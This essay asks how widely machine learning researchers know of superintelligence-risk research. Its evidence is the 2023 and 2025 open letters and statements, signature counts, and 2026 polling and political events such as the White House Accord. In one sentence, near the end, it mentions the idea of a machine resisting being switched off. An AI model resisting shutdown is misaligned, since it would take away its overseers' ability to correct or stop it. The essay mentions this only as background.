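In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The risks it described included loss of control of civilisation, propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a signatory might have been thinking of any of these.

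The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023 and was less ambiguous. Its one sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that people who shared the concern would know that others did too. This aim made sense if Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was right that researchers who raised the subject risked ridicule.

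On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a third statement, this one explicitly about superintelligence. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed at the launch, according to The Decoder's *the ai pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. By its next newsletter, the institute had almost 65,000 signatures. It named Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, among the signatories.

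There seems to be no reliable count of the machine learning researchers who signed any of the three. For the third, a count would add little. AI Impacts contacted more than 20,000 researchers for its 2023 survey, so even if all of the first 1,000 signatories had been among them, the lower limit on awareness would be only about 5%. The actual lower limit would be smaller, because the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

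A signature also does not prove that the signer knew of the research. The 2025 statement explains what superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous, so a person could agree with it on first reading. A missing signature is even less informative, because a researcher may know the literature thoroughly but think a ban unworkable, avoid open letters on principle, or have an employer who would rather they didn't sign.

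As evidence of awareness, the statements matter more for the people who read about them than for those who signed. Each attracted heavy press coverage, and machine learning researchers pay attention to Hinton and Bengio. Researchers who worked in the field through 2023 very likely heard that two of its founders were worried about extinction.

### Public exposure in 2026

By autumn 2026, concern about superintelligence risk had spread beyond AI research. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's November comparison of surveys. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

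The poll is weaker evidence than it seems because, like ESPAI's questions about extinction, it told respondents about the threat. The president's remark is stronger evidence, since politicians rarely deny a fear that their audience hasn't heard of.

If so many people outside the field have come across the idea, a researcher who builds AI systems for a living very probably has too, if only through questions from relatives. This reasoning is strongest for the United States, where all three events took place, and it may not hold for a doctoral student in a country whose newspapers cover AI mainly as an industry.

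Someone who hears about the worry from a president or a relative may learn little about the research. News reports seldom explain why a machine might resist being switched off even if it hated no one, or mention that people have been working on the problem since 2000. A researcher could follow all the events of September 2026 and still think of the danger as a robot rebellion.

The accord may even make awareness harder to measure. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. An American researcher who reports knowing of research on superintelligence risk in a future survey might mean research on the risks of any kind of AI, such as biased hiring software.
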